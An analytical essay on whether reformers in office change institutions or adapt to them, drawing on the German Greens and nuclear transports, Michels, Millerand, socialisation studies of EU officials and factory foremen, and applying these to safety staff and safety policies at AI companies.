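# Do safety-minded reformers in power change institutions or adapt to them?

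## What counts as accommodation, and how can it be recognised?

The German Greens gained support by opposing nuclear power, and their leaders had long been prominent at protests against the trains that carry radioactive waste to a storage site at Gorleben. In early 2001 Jürgen Trittin, by then the Green federal environment minister, told party members that they had no reason to demonstrate against the next train.

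"The requirements for carrying through the transports are in place," Trittin wrote, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2001), a Trotskyist publication hostile to the Greens. The Financial Times' *Greens discover nuclear transport is not so very bad* (2001) described Green ministers as "coming to the industry's rescue". *Nuclear train reaches destination, leaving Greens in need of scapegoat* (Karacs, 2001) reported that when the train ran at the end of March, 20,000 police were in the region, four protesters had set themselves in concrete between the sleepers, and most Green leaders were absent. Around that time, demonstrators near Gorleben called Trittin a traitor, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2010).

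Accommodation is a reformer's adjustment of aims or conduct to an institution's existing constraints, instead of changing those constraints. People who joined AI companies to make them safer, and who now help decide which models to release, face the charge of accommodation. When it happens through small steps, none of which looks like a change of purpose, it is called drift. The definition excludes people who change course because the evidence changed. A group can also appear to have accommodated because its most worried members left, even if nobody who stayed has adjusted.

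### Five explanations for one reversal

The post may have changed Trittin's beliefs. Such a change in attitudes, caused by the position a person holds, is called a role effect. A minister answers for public order and spends the week with officials, plant operators and police, and after a year or two the protest may start to look like the problem. Showing a role effect requires the person's views before and after the appointment, along with the views of similar people who stayed where they were. Seymour Lieberman made this comparison in his study of factory workers who became foremen or union stewards. For Trittin there are only public statements. In one, he said the party leadership had nothing against blockades as such but rejected the aims of these ones, which sounds like a change of belief. But ministers defend government policy in public whatever they think of it, so statements made in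 office are weak evidence of what he believed.

Trittin may also have kept his beliefs while constraints changed his conduct. A structural constraint is a pressure, such as competition, dependence on investors or a legal duty, that acts on whoever holds the post. The environment ministry, BMUV, pointed out in *Last hurdle taken for Act on phasing out nuclear power* that Germany had sent nuclear waste abroad for reprocessing and had a duty to take it back. A Christian Democrat minister would have had the same duty. The law that Trittin's ministry promoted banned new shipments to foreign reprocessing plants from July 2005 and left only the return journeys. This fits an opponent of transports who stopped the ones he could and let through the ones he had to. The clearest way to test whether a constraint caused a change in conduct is to see if people return to their old conduct when it lifts while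 they are still in the post.

Alternatively, Trittin may have learned something true. In 1998 his predecessor, Angela Merkel, had stopped the transports after tests found dangerous levels of radiation in the containers. In an interview with the German police union, GdP, Trittin described new rules that required operators to clean the casks more thoroughly, take more measurements, document them in full and report any breach of the limits. The rules for casks of a different design, which came from abroad, were still unsettled, and he said he could not yet decide on those transports. This looks like the conduct of someone whose objection had been answered. But a critic in Blätter, a German political monthly, recalled that the Greens had raised other objections in opposition, including that nobody had run drop tests on original casks. The critic complained that in office, a Green minister and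 a Green head of the radiation protection agency took the manufacturers' side.

People who have learned something can name the evidence that changed their minds, and that evidence answers the objection they used to make. Cleaning rules, for example, answer an objection about contamination but not one about drop tests. Other people who see the evidence and have no post to protect should move toward the same view. The best sign of learning is a record, made before the appointment, of what would change the person's mind.

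The remaining possibility is that Trittin himself made a trade, giving up one aim for a larger one. In June 2000 the coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had decided to phase out every nuclear power station. Sato, a researcher at Osaka University, writes that the Greens had to make major concessions, to the dismay of the anti-nuclear movement. Greens in Lower Saxony, where Gorleben lies, publicly criticised the agreement. According to the police union GdP, Trittin told its leaders that the agreement would give power stations their own interim stores, so transports to Gorleben would soon become unnecessary. On this reading, he allowed some transports so that they would eventually stop. Someone who makes a trade can state its terms beforehand, and should go back into opposition if the other side breaks them.

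Something like that happened in 2010. A new government extended the lives of Germany's 17 reactors by an average of 12 years, and Trittin, by then the Greens' leader in parliament, planned to join the protest against another waste train from France, according to *Nuclear protests* by Bowen, Levitz and Mara. The Greens complained that the government had torn apart a consensus in society, the broadcaster DW reported. The trade explains this well. But Trittin had also left the ministry in 2005, so a role effect could have worn off, and the duties of office no longer bound him. His conduct at a transport between 2005 and the extension, when he was out of office and the phase-out still stood, would be better evidence than the 2010 protest.

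### Selection, worked through

Selection is a change in a group's average views caused by who joins, rises or leaves, without any individual changing their views. It can explain why a party, a ministry or a safety team changed course, but not why one person did.

Average concern among a company's safety staff can fall without anyone changing their mind. Suppose ten safety staff rate their concern about the company's models from 1 to 10, with one person at each score. Their mean score is 5.5. If the three most concerned, at 8, 9 and 10, resign, the mean for the remaining seven is 4.0.

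An outsider with two anonymous surveys would conclude that the team had softened. The remedy is to follow persons instead of averages, because the change in the mean splits into two parts:

change in mean = (stayers' mean after − stayers' mean before) + (stayers' mean before − whole team's mean before)

The first bracket measures the change in individuals' views, and the second measures the effect of departures. In the example, this gives (4.0 − 4.0) + (4.0 − 5.5) = −1.5. If each of the seven had also become half a point less worried, the new mean would be 3.5, and 0.5 of the total fall of 2.0 would come from changed minds and 1.5 from resignations.

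Hiring can hide the loss. If the company fills the three places with people who score 4, the team is back to ten people but the mean stays at 4.0. Promotion has a similar effect on leadership. If executives choose the next head of safety from those who score 4 or less, the person who advises on releases will be someone who was never among the most worried. Selection can also raise the mean, which would have risen to 7.0 if the three least concerned people had left instead.

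Real cases are rarely this clear-cut. Holden Karnofsky led the 2026 rewrite in which Anthropic gave up an implied promise to pause. As the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky was not at the company when it made its original commitments, though he had helped devise policies of that kind from outside.

### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | Same person's views, before and after | After leaving the post | Reasons stated in advance | When the constraint lifts |
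|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role effect | Change after the appointment; similar people without the post do not change | Views tend to drift back | None, or reasons for the opposite course | Conduct stays as it is |
| Structural constraint | Private views stay the same | Old conduct returns | The person may have named the limit | Old conduct returns, even in the post |
| Learning | Change follows a piece of evidence; outsiders who see it change too | New view lasts | The person said what evidence would count | Conduct stays as it is |
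| Selection | No individual changes, only the average | Leavers hold the views they always held | Newcomers held their views before they joined | Conduct stays as it is until the people change |
| Trade | Both aims stay the same | Opposition returns if the bargain breaks | The person stated the terms | The concession ends unless the bargain still needs it |

More than one row can be true of the same person, and some columns are harder to fill than others. Surveys that follow named staff over time are scarce. Resignations are easier to observe, but they are also subject to selection. Those who leave may be those who disagreed most, so a critical former employee may never have accommodated. Former staff may also still hold shares. Statements made in advance are easy to check if they are specific. A warning that "we may revise this policy" fits every revision, so it supports none of the five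 rows.

### When a compromise beats a refusal

Accommodation is not always a failure. Suppose a safety lead can refuse to approve a release, with a one in five chance of stopping it, or approve it in return for safeguards that remove half of the expected harm. Refusing would reduce the expected harm by a fifth, compared with half for the compromise. The comparison changes if a refusal would alert people outside the company, or if each concession makes the next one harder to resist. It also depends on estimates made by someone who usually has a stake in the answer.

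If Trittin had refused the trains, he would have breached the duty to take the waste back and might have broken up the coalition that was to pass the phase-out law. The law passed but proved less secure than the Greens had hoped, because a later government extended the reactors' lives and reversed that decision only after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause on advancing AI, backed by regulation. Since most people did not share them, he supported company safety policies as a "robustly good compromise". After joining Anthropic, Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued for getting the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". He wrote that very burdensome demands that protect little take safety staff away from more important work, tempt colleagues to meet the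 letter of a rule and ignore its spirit, and make people dislike safety measures in general.

He defended compromise in a 2023 essay, before he took the post, which counts against the role alone explaining his position. But the essay is not a clean baseline, because he was already married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her, as he disclosed in it.

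### AI companies and their safety staff

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. A few companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, train these models on very large numbers of specialised chips. They sell access to the models as chat assistants or as a service that other firms build into their products. They also use new models internally, sometimes well before any customer does. A deployment decision is therefore a decision about whether, when and with what safeguards to put a model into use, inside or outside the company.

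Safety staff are employees whose job is to find, measure or reduce the dangers of these models. Some test whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, some look for signs that it deceives the people who supervise it, and others build protections. Karnofsky describes one such protection at Anthropic, a set of filters called classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The filters have to withstand jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. Researchers developed the filters, but keeping them in place involved much of the company. Engineers had to fit them into the product and run them cheaply. Staff also had to respond to customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partner firms selling the model on their own platforms ran the same filters. Many of the people needed for this work were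 busy with other priorities and had their own ideas of what was dangerous. Work like this leaves room for a small concession at every step, and that is where drift would occur.

Most safety staff advise rather than decide. Senior executives generally decide whether to release a model, with some oversight from the board, though arrangements differ between companies. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who takes part in the company's many decisions that bear on its safety policy. Karnofsky reported to this officer as an adviser. When the company activated stronger protections in May 2025, it wanted a written explanation, for its board and the public, of why it believed the protections met its own standard. A specialist promoted to such a post moves from giving warnings to weighing them against the drawbacks of acting on them.

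A company safety policy is a document in which a developer publishes which dangers it will look for and which safeguards it will have as its models become more capable. The typical rule is that it is not safe to train or release a model with capability X unless protection Y is in place. Karnofsky, who worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, gives three purposes. The first is to make companies hurry to build protections, because they would be embarrassed to miss their own standards. The second is to have companies try out practices, which makes those practices easier for governments to require. The third is to help people agree on what the risks are. He says a voluntary pause by one company was not a core goal.

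Others understood the policies more strictly. *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group, quotes the institute's Sarah Myers West describing Anthropic's original policy as a pledge to stop building models if their capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early defence of such policies, claimed that good ones could reduce risk dramatically, partly by making a pause more likely, and that voluntary ones were no substitute for regulation.

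The company that writes such a policy can also rewrite it, as Anthropic did on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises the main reason as Anthropic's concern that it would fall behind if it slowed down while others did not. One critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. That objection is hard to answer if the policies are treated as promises. They are still useful for the tests in the table, because each version is dated and an outsider can compare what a company said it would do with what it did when the condition was met.

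## Why would office change a reformer's course?

Published policies can show that a company changed its conduct, but rarely why. Several theories from political sociology attribute such changes to the institution. According to these theories, anyone who took the post would face much the same pressure, and most people would give in. The theories differ on where the pressure comes from and whether it affects reformers' beliefs, conduct or allies.

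### How servants of a movement become its masters

The sociologist Robert Michels was active in the German Social Democratic Party (SPD) from 1902 to 1907 (Jacobin, *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy*, 2024). In *Political Parties* (1911) he set out what became known as the iron law of oligarchy, the claim that every organisation ends up under the rule of a few. He looked for evidence in revolutionary parties because they opposed such rule on principle. He reasoned that if even these parties came to be ruled by a few, the same tendency must exist in every organisation that pursues definite ends.

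He begins by arguing that workers have to organise because a lone worker is defenceless against an employer. Ten thousand members cannot meet in one hall to settle every dispute, so they choose delegates, whom they control closely at first. Leagues of Italian farm workers required a four-fifths majority to elect a chief, who could not open wage talks without a written authority signed by every member. Many early English unions filled posts by rotation or by lot.

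As the work gets harder, delegates have to know the law, write good letters and speak well, so the movement can no longer choose them by lottery and begins to train its officials. The SPD had run a school for officials in Berlin since 1906. Of the 141 students in 1910–11, Michels counted 52 who were experienced employees of the movement, 49 who went straight into party or union jobs, and 40 who had to return to manual work. Students who failed to get a post tended to resent the party that had encouraged them to study.

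Leaders who enter parliament grow more distant from ordinary party members. They take up the work reluctantly, come to enjoy it, and master subjects such as taxation and foreign policy, which comrades with ordinary jobs have no time to study. Nobody can replace them at short notice, and dismissing a respected leader would discredit the party. Michels thought that being indispensable was the main source of a leader's power. Leaders can even use resignation to put pressure on members. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian chamber gave up their seats because the rank and file disagreed with them about a general strike, and voters re-elected all but three of them.

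The argument so far explains why leaders gain power, but not why they would use it cautiously. Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy*, distinguish the concentration of power from goal transformation, in which leaders acquire an interest in preserving the organisation itself and its aims move away from what the members want. This could happen in a party that pays salaries, because its officials would lose their living and their standing if a strike ruined the party. Michels concluded that the normal growth of an organisation gives even the most revolutionary party an "indelible stamp of conservatism".

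He blamed this partly on psychological changes in leaders over their careers, which would be a role effect. He put more weight on the tactical and technical needs of any disciplined organisation, which affect whoever leads it. A party could limit a role effect by replacing its leaders often, but the new leaders would face the same organisational needs.

Michels's evidence is weaker than the word "law" suggests. He collected striking examples and explained away those that didn't fit. When miners in the Ruhr went on strike in 1905 against the wishes of their union leaders, he attributed this to a misunderstanding. When leaders gave way to their members, he called the submission feigned. It is hard to think of an event he would have accepted as a counterexample. He also believed that Germans had an extreme need to be given orders, which would make the German party a poor basis for a law about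 all organisations. His meaning is also disputed. John D. May argues in *Democracy, Organization, Michels* that Michels's book gives a favourable account of how well organisation and democracy go together.

### A socialist joins the cabinet

Michels was writing about people who lead their own movement. Reformers who enter an institution their opponents control face a different problem, which European socialists were debating a decade before his book. On 22 June 1899, Alexandre Millerand became the first socialist leader to join a non-socialist cabinet, as minister of commerce in the French government of Pierre Waldeck-Rousseau. One of his colleagues was General Gaston de Galliffet, who had played a leading part in the brutal suppression of the Paris Commune, the revolutionary city government of 1871 (Brie and Schütrumpf, *The Millerand Case*, 2021).

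In *The Socialist Crisis in France*, the Marxist theorist Rosa Luxemburg wrote that Jean Jaurès, who led the socialists supporting Millerand, gave three reasons for Millerand to join the government: the Republic needed defending, a socialist minister could win reforms for workers, and the road to socialism would in any case pass through a period of shared power. The danger to the Republic later became the main argument. Millerand's supporters feared a coup by monarchists and nationalists.

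Luxemburg opposed the move. In her July 1899 article *A tactical issue*, she asked whether joining a government was the same kind of work as sitting in a parliament or on a local council, or whether it broke with socialist principles. While a deputy can vote against the government, a minister has to administer the order he opposes and shares the blame for what it does.

Luxemburg later argued that Millerand's appointment closed off the three ways socialists in opposition win concessions. In her account, they put pressure on rival parties at elections with their advanced demands, arouse public opinion by attacking the government, and attract followers through agitation until the government has to reckon with them. With Millerand in the cabinet, she argued, the socialists around Jaurès would hurt themselves if they attacked it for its half-measures. The cabinet later had the Chamber pass an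 amnesty that covered the Republic's attackers and also denied legal redress to people they had falsely accused. Any socialist who objected to the amnesty was objecting to a government that included Millerand.

On this account, Millerand could have stayed a convinced socialist and his movement would still have lost much of its ability to press the government. The German Greens faced the same difficulty when Trittin was in office.

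Reformers may also go silent themselves. In *Can movements keep politicians from inevitably selling out?*, Engler and Engler retell a story from US senator Elizabeth Warren's memoir. In April 2009, Warren was on a panel monitoring the US Treasury's economic rescue plan, and Larry Summers, President Obama's chief economic adviser, took her to dinner. He told her that outsiders can say what they like, but insiders don't listen to them. Insiders get a hearing, he said, and in return they never criticise other insiders.

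Luxemburg took part in the dispute, and she assumed that socialists were winning more in opposition than a minister could. She gave no count of concessions before and after June 1899 to settle the question. She accepted that a socialist might enter a government in "absolutely exceptional cases", and that a flat refusal would be dogmatic if the minister joined only to carry out a set task. But she denied that France in 1899 was such a case. On her reasoning, a socialist could take office on stated terms and with an end date, but not with neither.

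### Co-optation

Waldeck-Rousseau gained a minister whose friends could no longer attack the government freely. Co-optation means bringing critics into an organisation in a way that reduces the threat they pose to it. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick examined co-optation at the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American federal agency, and what the agency gave up in return for local support.

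Michels had already described a clear case in the SPD and the trade unions. Their leaders disliked the Young Socialist movement when it first appeared, but put themselves at its head once they saw that they could not suppress it. They founded a central committee with four members each from the party executive, the unions and the Young Socialists. The young members could speak at every meeting, but the other eight members could outvote them. Michels wrote that the leaders justified this arrangement by claiming that young people could not choose and control their own leaders wisely.

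Institutions can also adapt to their critics, as Selznick's agency did. An organisation that badly needs its critics' support may have to change its own programme to get it. Who gives way depends largely on what the critics could do if they refused to join. Before the committee existed, the Young Socialists could threaten to build a rival movement. Afterwards they had a third of the votes on a body their elders controlled.

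### Dependence on investors

Co-optation usually involves someone making an offer, but the political scientists Charles Lindblom and Adam Przeworski described a pressure that can work without anyone intending it. Governments depend on private investment for jobs and tax revenue, but they do not control it. If business owners expect a reform to reduce their profits, they invest less, perhaps before the law takes effect. Firms then hire fewer people, tax revenue falls and voters blame the government.

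Timing makes this worse for the reformer. Suppose a reform costs a country 3 units of income in its first year, because investors hold back, and brings in 2 units a year from the third year onwards. By the end of the fourth year the country is 1 unit better off, but a government that faces an election after two years has only the loss to show voters.

A minister who foresees this may drop the reform before any investor complains. That makes the theory hard to test, because outsiders can't tell whether ministers were afraid to propose a reform or no longer wanted it.

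Money puts more direct pressure on American legislators. Steve Israel, a former member of Congress whom Engler and Engler quote, said that in the early 2000s he spent at most two hours a day raising funds. After a 2010 Supreme Court decision allowed much more election spending, he spent as many as four. Senator Bernie Sanders recalled colleagues who liked his proposals, such as breaking up the large banks, but would not vote for them because Wall Street would put millions into their opponents' campaigns.

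If Sanders remembered correctly, his colleagues kept their views and changed only their votes, as one would expect under a structural constraint. Keith Ellison, another former member of Congress, described how views can shift too. Colleagues and lobbyists explain all day how things work, he said, and a legislator who knows they are wrong will "halfway believe" them after a while. In that case, a constraint on conduct has turned into a role effect. Both men were describing pressures on politicians like themselves, and their recollections cannot establish how often either effect occurs.

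### Does the iron law hold?

Michels's theory is the easiest of these to test with numbers, because it links the concentration of power to an organisation's growth, which can be measured. Shaw and Hill tested it on wikis, websites that their own readers write and edit. Wikis ought to favour democracy, because members do not need a hall to meet in, anyone can help write the rules, and a wiki can appoint as many administrators as it likes at no cost. Administrators have powers that ordinary contributors lack, such as deleting pages and blocking users.

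Shaw and Hill began with 76,473 wikis hosted by a company called Wikia, kept the one per cent with the most contributors, and removed those with faulty data, which left 683. They had every edit up to April 2010 and followed each wiki week by week. If Michels was right, as a wiki grew it should become less likely to appoint new administrators, and its existing administrators should do more of the governing and more often undo the work of experienced contributors. Shaw and Hill counted only reversals of experienced contributors' work because administrators also have to remove spam and vandalism.

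All three predictions held on average. When the number of contributors grew about 2.7-fold (one unit on the study's logarithmic scale), the odds that a wiki would appoint a new administrator in a given week fell by 19 per cent. With the same growth, administrators made about 2.5 per cent more edits to the pages where a community sets its rules, after allowing for total activity there. They also undid about 4.6 per cent more edits by experienced contributors. In their text, Shaw and Hill link increases of 3 and 5 per cent to only 1 per cent growth in contributors, but their coefficients imply the much weaker relationship given here.

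The result on appointments is the most persuasive. The Seattle Wiki, for example, kept gaining contributors until 2010 but appointed no administrator after late 2005. The other two effects are slight, amounting to fractions of an edit per week for a typical wiki, as Shaw and Hill acknowledge. The test of goal transformation is also indirect. When an administrator undoes an experienced contributor's edit, the two disagree about what the page should say, and the administrator may be right. Nobody asked the administrators what they wanted when they started. The study is therefore fair evidence that power concentrates as organisations grow, but it does little to show that the people who hold power change their aims.

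It also raises a difficulty for Michels's explanation, which traced oligarchy mainly to the technical need for leaders who are hard to replace. That need should be weaker on a wiki, yet the founding group still kept the posts. Perhaps early members prefer to keep control, or later ones do not care enough to ask for it.

Piotr Konieczny's 2009 study of Wikipedia, however, found many factors that prevent or slow the development of oligarchy there. This need not contradict Shaw and Hill's larger study, which describes an average across hundreds of sites. Shaw and Hill note that some of the wikis they studied looked more democratic than others, and they leave the reason to future research.

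Unions provide older cases. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied the International Typographical Union, an American printers' union with remarkably democratic institutions. According to Shaw and Hill's summary, they credited a strong culture of participation that cut across levels of authority and experience. Kim Voss and Rachel Sherman's *Breaking the Iron Law of Oligarchy* (2000) studied American unions that had become radical again. Michels thought the stamp of conservatism was indelible, so a union that recovers its radicalism challenges his theory in a way that the printers do not.

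The clearest condition in the printers' case is a membership that actively helps run the organisation. Michels also qualified his argument in this direction, writing that leaders always defeat the masses "if only they remain united", and that when they do give ground it is usually because a rival group is about to displace them. Engler and Engler similarly argue that the few elected reformers who resist the pressures of Washington rely on grass-roots organisations that support them and hold them to account. Both writers sympathise with such movements, and they do not compare politicians who had this backing with similar ones who lacked it.

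These people also have to stay. Shaw and Hill cite earlier research suggesting that voluntary associations are less democratic when members can easily leave. If an administrator keeps deleting a wiki contributor's work, the contributor can stop editing, which leaves one fewer critic.

Even when reformers give up an aim, the institution may still change. The British Labour Party, founded in 1900, wanted to abolish the House of Lords, then a chamber of hereditary aristocrats, but never did so despite repeated opportunities. In *Explaining Institutional Change*, Mahoney and Thelen describe how a Liberal government reduced the chamber's powers in 1911, a Conservative one added members appointed for life in 1958, and a Labour one removed most of the hereditary members around 2000. They argue that these modest steps added up to a fundamental transformation, and that the chamber has even become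 a significant defender of civil liberties. Labour can't be credited with the whole result, since other parties took two of the three steps.

### Predictions for a company under competition

Michels's theory applies only partly to an AI company. Employees do not elect executives, so there is no internal democracy to lose. But being indispensable could still help a reformer. A safety researcher whom nobody can replace can threaten to resign, as the Italian deputies did, and a company racing its rivals may prefer to give way. The threat stops working once the company has trained a replacement.

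If dependence on investors is the main pressure, a company will behave in much the same way whoever is in charge. It has to pay for specialised chips long before customers pay for the finished model, and investors can take their money to a competitor. A chief executive who worries about safety and one who cares only about sales would then release similar models at about the same time and with similar safeguards. Their choices would differ only when the company has some slack, such as a long lead or patient investors. Executives who defend a release by arguing that a less careful rival would otherwise lead are relying on this theory, so they are committed to slowing down when the pressure eases.

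The kind of leader Michels described would not slow down, having come to value the company's survival and growth as ends in themselves. If his theory is right, time in office should affect a leader's decisions more than the convictions they arrived with. A new reformer might run the company differently from their predecessor for a year or two, but the difference would then shrink, even if competition stayed the same.

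Luxemburg's argument implies that the leader does matter, but in a way reformers would not welcome. If people from the safety movement run a company, their friends outside may hesitate to attack it. The company could then have more freedom to take risks, because it would face less criticism than an ordinary business for the same decision. One could test this by comparing how the same campaigners responded to similar releases from companies whose leaders they knew and from companies whose leaders they did not know.

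The outcome of co-optation depends on the powers of the post. Safety staff who can only advise are in a weaker position than the Young Socialists, who at least had four votes, and they should have little effect on deployment decisions, however sincere they are. If the head of safety can block a release, the company's conduct should depend on who holds the post. Executives would then have a reason to appoint someone who rarely blocks anything.

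## Does a new position change what people believe?

Michels thought holding office changed leaders' minds, but he had no record of their earlier beliefs. Seymour Lieberman collected such a record from ordinary workers in an American factory. His article, *The Effects of Changes in Roles on the Attitudes of Role Occupants*, appeared in the journal *Human Relations* in 1956.

Lieberman first surveyed the workers about their views of the company, its managers, the union and the pay system. Management later made some of them foremen, who supervise other workers for the company. Union members elected others as stewards, who take up members' grievances. Lieberman then surveyed both groups again, along with workers who had stayed in their old jobs but resembled the new foremen and stewards in background and earlier answers.

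The new foremen had become more favourable to management, and the new stewards more favourable to the union. Workers who had taken neither role changed much less. The foremen also changed their views more than the stewards did, perhaps because their lives had changed more. A foreman left the union and acted for management all day, while a steward kept his ordinary job and did union work alongside it.

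The company later cut back, and some of the foremen returned to the shop floor. Some stewards also lost or gave up their posts. When Lieberman surveyed everyone a third time, the former foremen had largely gone back to the opinions they had held as workers, while the men who were still foremen had kept their new ones. The reversal was less clear among the former stewards.

This design deals with selection better than almost any other study of people in office. Managers may well prefer to promote workers who already like them, but those workers would have given friendly answers in the first survey, so their opinions would have had little room to rise. The comparison group controls for events that affected the whole factory, such as a pay rise. Managers may also have noticed which workers were warming to them and promoted those. Matching workers on their earlier answers cannot rule this out,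 because two workers with the same opinion may be changing their minds in different directions. The third survey helps, because a man who was warming to management anyway had no obvious reason to cool when he lost the post.

The reversal also counts against the idea that the foremen's views changed because they had learned something true about how the factory worked. If they had, they should still have known it back on the shop floor. But a man who has lost a better job may resent the people who took it away, and resentment would produce the same answers as the loss of a role. Interviews with foremen who stepped down by choice would help to separate these two explanations.

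The groups were small, especially the group of former foremen. In a group of ten, one person answering differently moves the result by ten percentage points. Everyone in the study worked for one firm. The foremen had not taken the job to reform the company, so the study shows that a post can change people's attitudes, but not that it changes people who took it to advance a cause.

### Do European politicians and officials "go native"?

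The European Union's institutions offer a test on people with firmer political views. Journalists and scholars have long suspected that politicians and officials who move to Brussels "go native", meaning that they come to want more power for the EU.

In *Between Nation, Party and Identity*, Scully (1999) examined whether members of the European Parliament came to support closer integration and greater powers for the Parliament during their time there, and found little evidence that they did. In his later book, *Becoming Europeans*, he drew on several sources of evidence about members' attitudes and behaviour and again concluded that members do not become more favourable to integration as they settle into the institution. Scully also tested how far members' opinions on a wide range of European questions carried over into what they did.

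He explained the result with a theory that politicians respond rationally to their situation. A member who wants another term usually needs a party at home to nominate them again, which the Parliament cannot do. So even a member who spends most of the week among enthusiasts for integration can still have good reason to think like their national party.

Permanent officials of the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, have weaker ties of this kind. They work for the Commission for years, and its staff rules forbid them to take instructions from any government. Hooghe (2005), in *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization*, reasoned that if any international organisation could shape its staff's beliefs, the Commission could. She surveyed its most senior officials around 1996, when 105 replied (about half), and again in 2001–02, when 93 replied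 (about two-fifths).

These officials were more pro-European than other people. Across thirteen policy areas, such as defence and the environment, their average support for decisions at European level was 65 per cent, compared with 56 per cent among national elites and 53 per cent among the public. Hooghe wanted to know whether working at the Commission had made them so. She measured their support for supranationalism, the view that European institutions rather than the member states should be at the centre of EU government, on a scale from 1 to 7. She then estimated how that support varied with length of service, holding other characteristics constant.

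Each extra year in the Commission was associated with a rise of 0.014 points on the scale of supranationalism, which was too small to distinguish from zero. At that rate, an official would take 71 years to move from neutral (4) to mildly supranationalist (5). The best predictor of officials' views was their home country. Officials from federal countries such as Germany and Belgium, who had grown up with power divided between levels of government, were more supranationalist than those from Britain or France.

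Among the 78 officials who had joined before the age of thirty, by contrast, each year of service was associated with a rise of 0.077 points, so a rise of one point would take about thirteen years. Hooghe argues that new experiences affect people more strongly when they have few earlier ones to compare them with. However, she found no sign that the first years in the post mattered more than later ones. The newcomers she interviewed said they were trying to understand the institution before doing anything else.

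Hooghe also looked for signs that people who already held supranationalist views were more likely to join the Commission or be chosen for it. Only about a quarter of the officials she interviewed gave the European ideal as a reason for joining, while 39 per cent mentioned building a career. Jacques Delors, the most supranationalist Commission president of the period, appointed people who shared his programme to important posts, but his recruits were not significantly more supranationalist than those of other presidents.

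Self-interest mattered more when a question touched on officials' own prospects. One such question was whether the Commission should fill its top posts on merit or keep informal quotas for each nationality. Hooghe described a Danish director who lost his chance of the highest rank when a younger Dane with better political connections took the post reserved for Denmark. In her 1996 survey, such interests explained officials' views on national influence better than their experience in the Commission did. An observer can therefore learn little about officials' deeper convictions from their opinions of rules that decide their own promotion.

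Hooghe's estimates have a weakness that Lieberman's do not, because she compared officials with different lengths of service instead of following the same officials over time. If the Commission had recruited idealists in the 1970s and careerists in the 1990s, the longest-serving officials would be the most supranationalist even if nobody had changed. Her comparison could also miss a real change in individuals if disappointed idealists tended to stay and contented ones left for better jobs. The same problems could affect her result for people who joined young.

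### The same officials, six years apart

Murdoch, Kassim and colleagues (2018), in *Do International Institutions Matter?*, tried to remove this weakness. Earlier research on whether international organisations change their staff had produced mixed results, but later scholars treated Hooghe's article and the journal issue it appeared in as proof that these organisations do not, although the issue's contributors disagreed. Lieberman had measured the same people twice half a century earlier, but as far as Murdoch and colleagues knew, nobody in this field had yet done so.

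The researchers had two surveys of Commission staff, from 2008 and 2014. Because both were anonymous, they looked for pairs of replies that matched on age, sex, nationality, education, department and year of entry. This gave 165 officials who almost certainly answered both surveys, about 9 per cent of those who answered the first. The officials had rated two statements on a five-point scale. One was that the College of Commissioners, the Commission's political leadership, should become the government of the EU. The other was that the member states should be the EU's central players.

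Most officials barely changed their answers. But between the surveys the Commission had broken up or merged several departments, for example by separating energy from transport, and the staff concerned had little say in it. Murdoch and colleagues reasoned that if a stable workplace gradually draws people towards an organisation's values, an upheaval should interrupt the process. They compared the average change in departments that the Commission had restructured with the change in those it had left alone:

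0.161 − (−0.163) = 0.324

Officials in undisturbed departments had become 0.161 points more favourable to European power, while those in restructured departments had become 0.163 points less favourable. The gap of 0.324 was statistically significant and equal to about a third of the typical spread in how much individuals changed. Planned rotations of senior managers, which staff expected, had no clear effect.

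Murdoch and colleagues concluded that international institutions shape the values of their staff, but their evidence is better for the effect of an upheaval than for the steady influence they wanted to demonstrate. The rise in undisturbed departments was not significant at the usual level, and it might reflect events that affected everyone, such as the financial crisis. The fall elsewhere could simply reflect resentment, since the College had imposed the restructuring and many staff regarded the splits as hostile. Officials whose department the College had just broken up might well become less keen on it as a government for Europe, whatever they felt about European integration. Lieberman's study of demoted foremen has the same problem, because in both studies the people who lost something also acquired a grievance against whoever took it.

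The effect of restructuring was strongest among women and among people who had joined after age thirty. The result for women is especially uncertain because the matched group included only about 40 women, and most of the group worked in undisturbed departments. Murdoch and colleagues also acknowledged that officials who were unhappy with the changes may have been more likely to answer the second survey.

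Even if the whole rise in undisturbed departments came from working there, the change would be slow, at roughly 0.04 points a year when converted to Hooghe's seven-point scale. That is about three times her estimate for all officials, but a one-point change would still take more than twenty years. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions and surveyed different ranks of staff, but neither suggests that a few years in Brussels make a sceptic enthusiastic.

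They also don't establish what kind of change takes place. *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, the introduction to the 2005 journal issue, distinguishes strategic calculation, role playing and normative suasion. In strategic calculation, people adopt the organisation's line because they benefit from it. In role playing, they do what the post seems to require without thinking it through, and in normative suasion, arguments convince them. Only people who have been convinced would be expected to keep their new views after they leave. Murdoch and colleagues thought their own results fitted beliefs that are added to older ones and depend on continued membership, which is also a fair description of Lieberman's foremen. Testing this interpretation would require a survey of officials after they had left the Commission.

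### Feminists in the American government

Commission officials mostly joined for a career. The feminists in Banaszak's *The Women's Movement Inside and Outside the State* (2010), who worked for the US federal government, are a closer match for reformers who enter an institution, because they were committed to a cause that much of the institution did not share. According to Bereni's (2011) review, they had held high positions in the administration since the 1960s and fought for women's causes from both inside and outside the state.

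Banaszak argues that the boundary between the American women's movement and the government was much less sharp than in most histories, which usually describe activists who worked outside the government and often against it, with a few official allies. A woman could draft regulations for a federal agency while belonging to an organisation pressing that agency to act.

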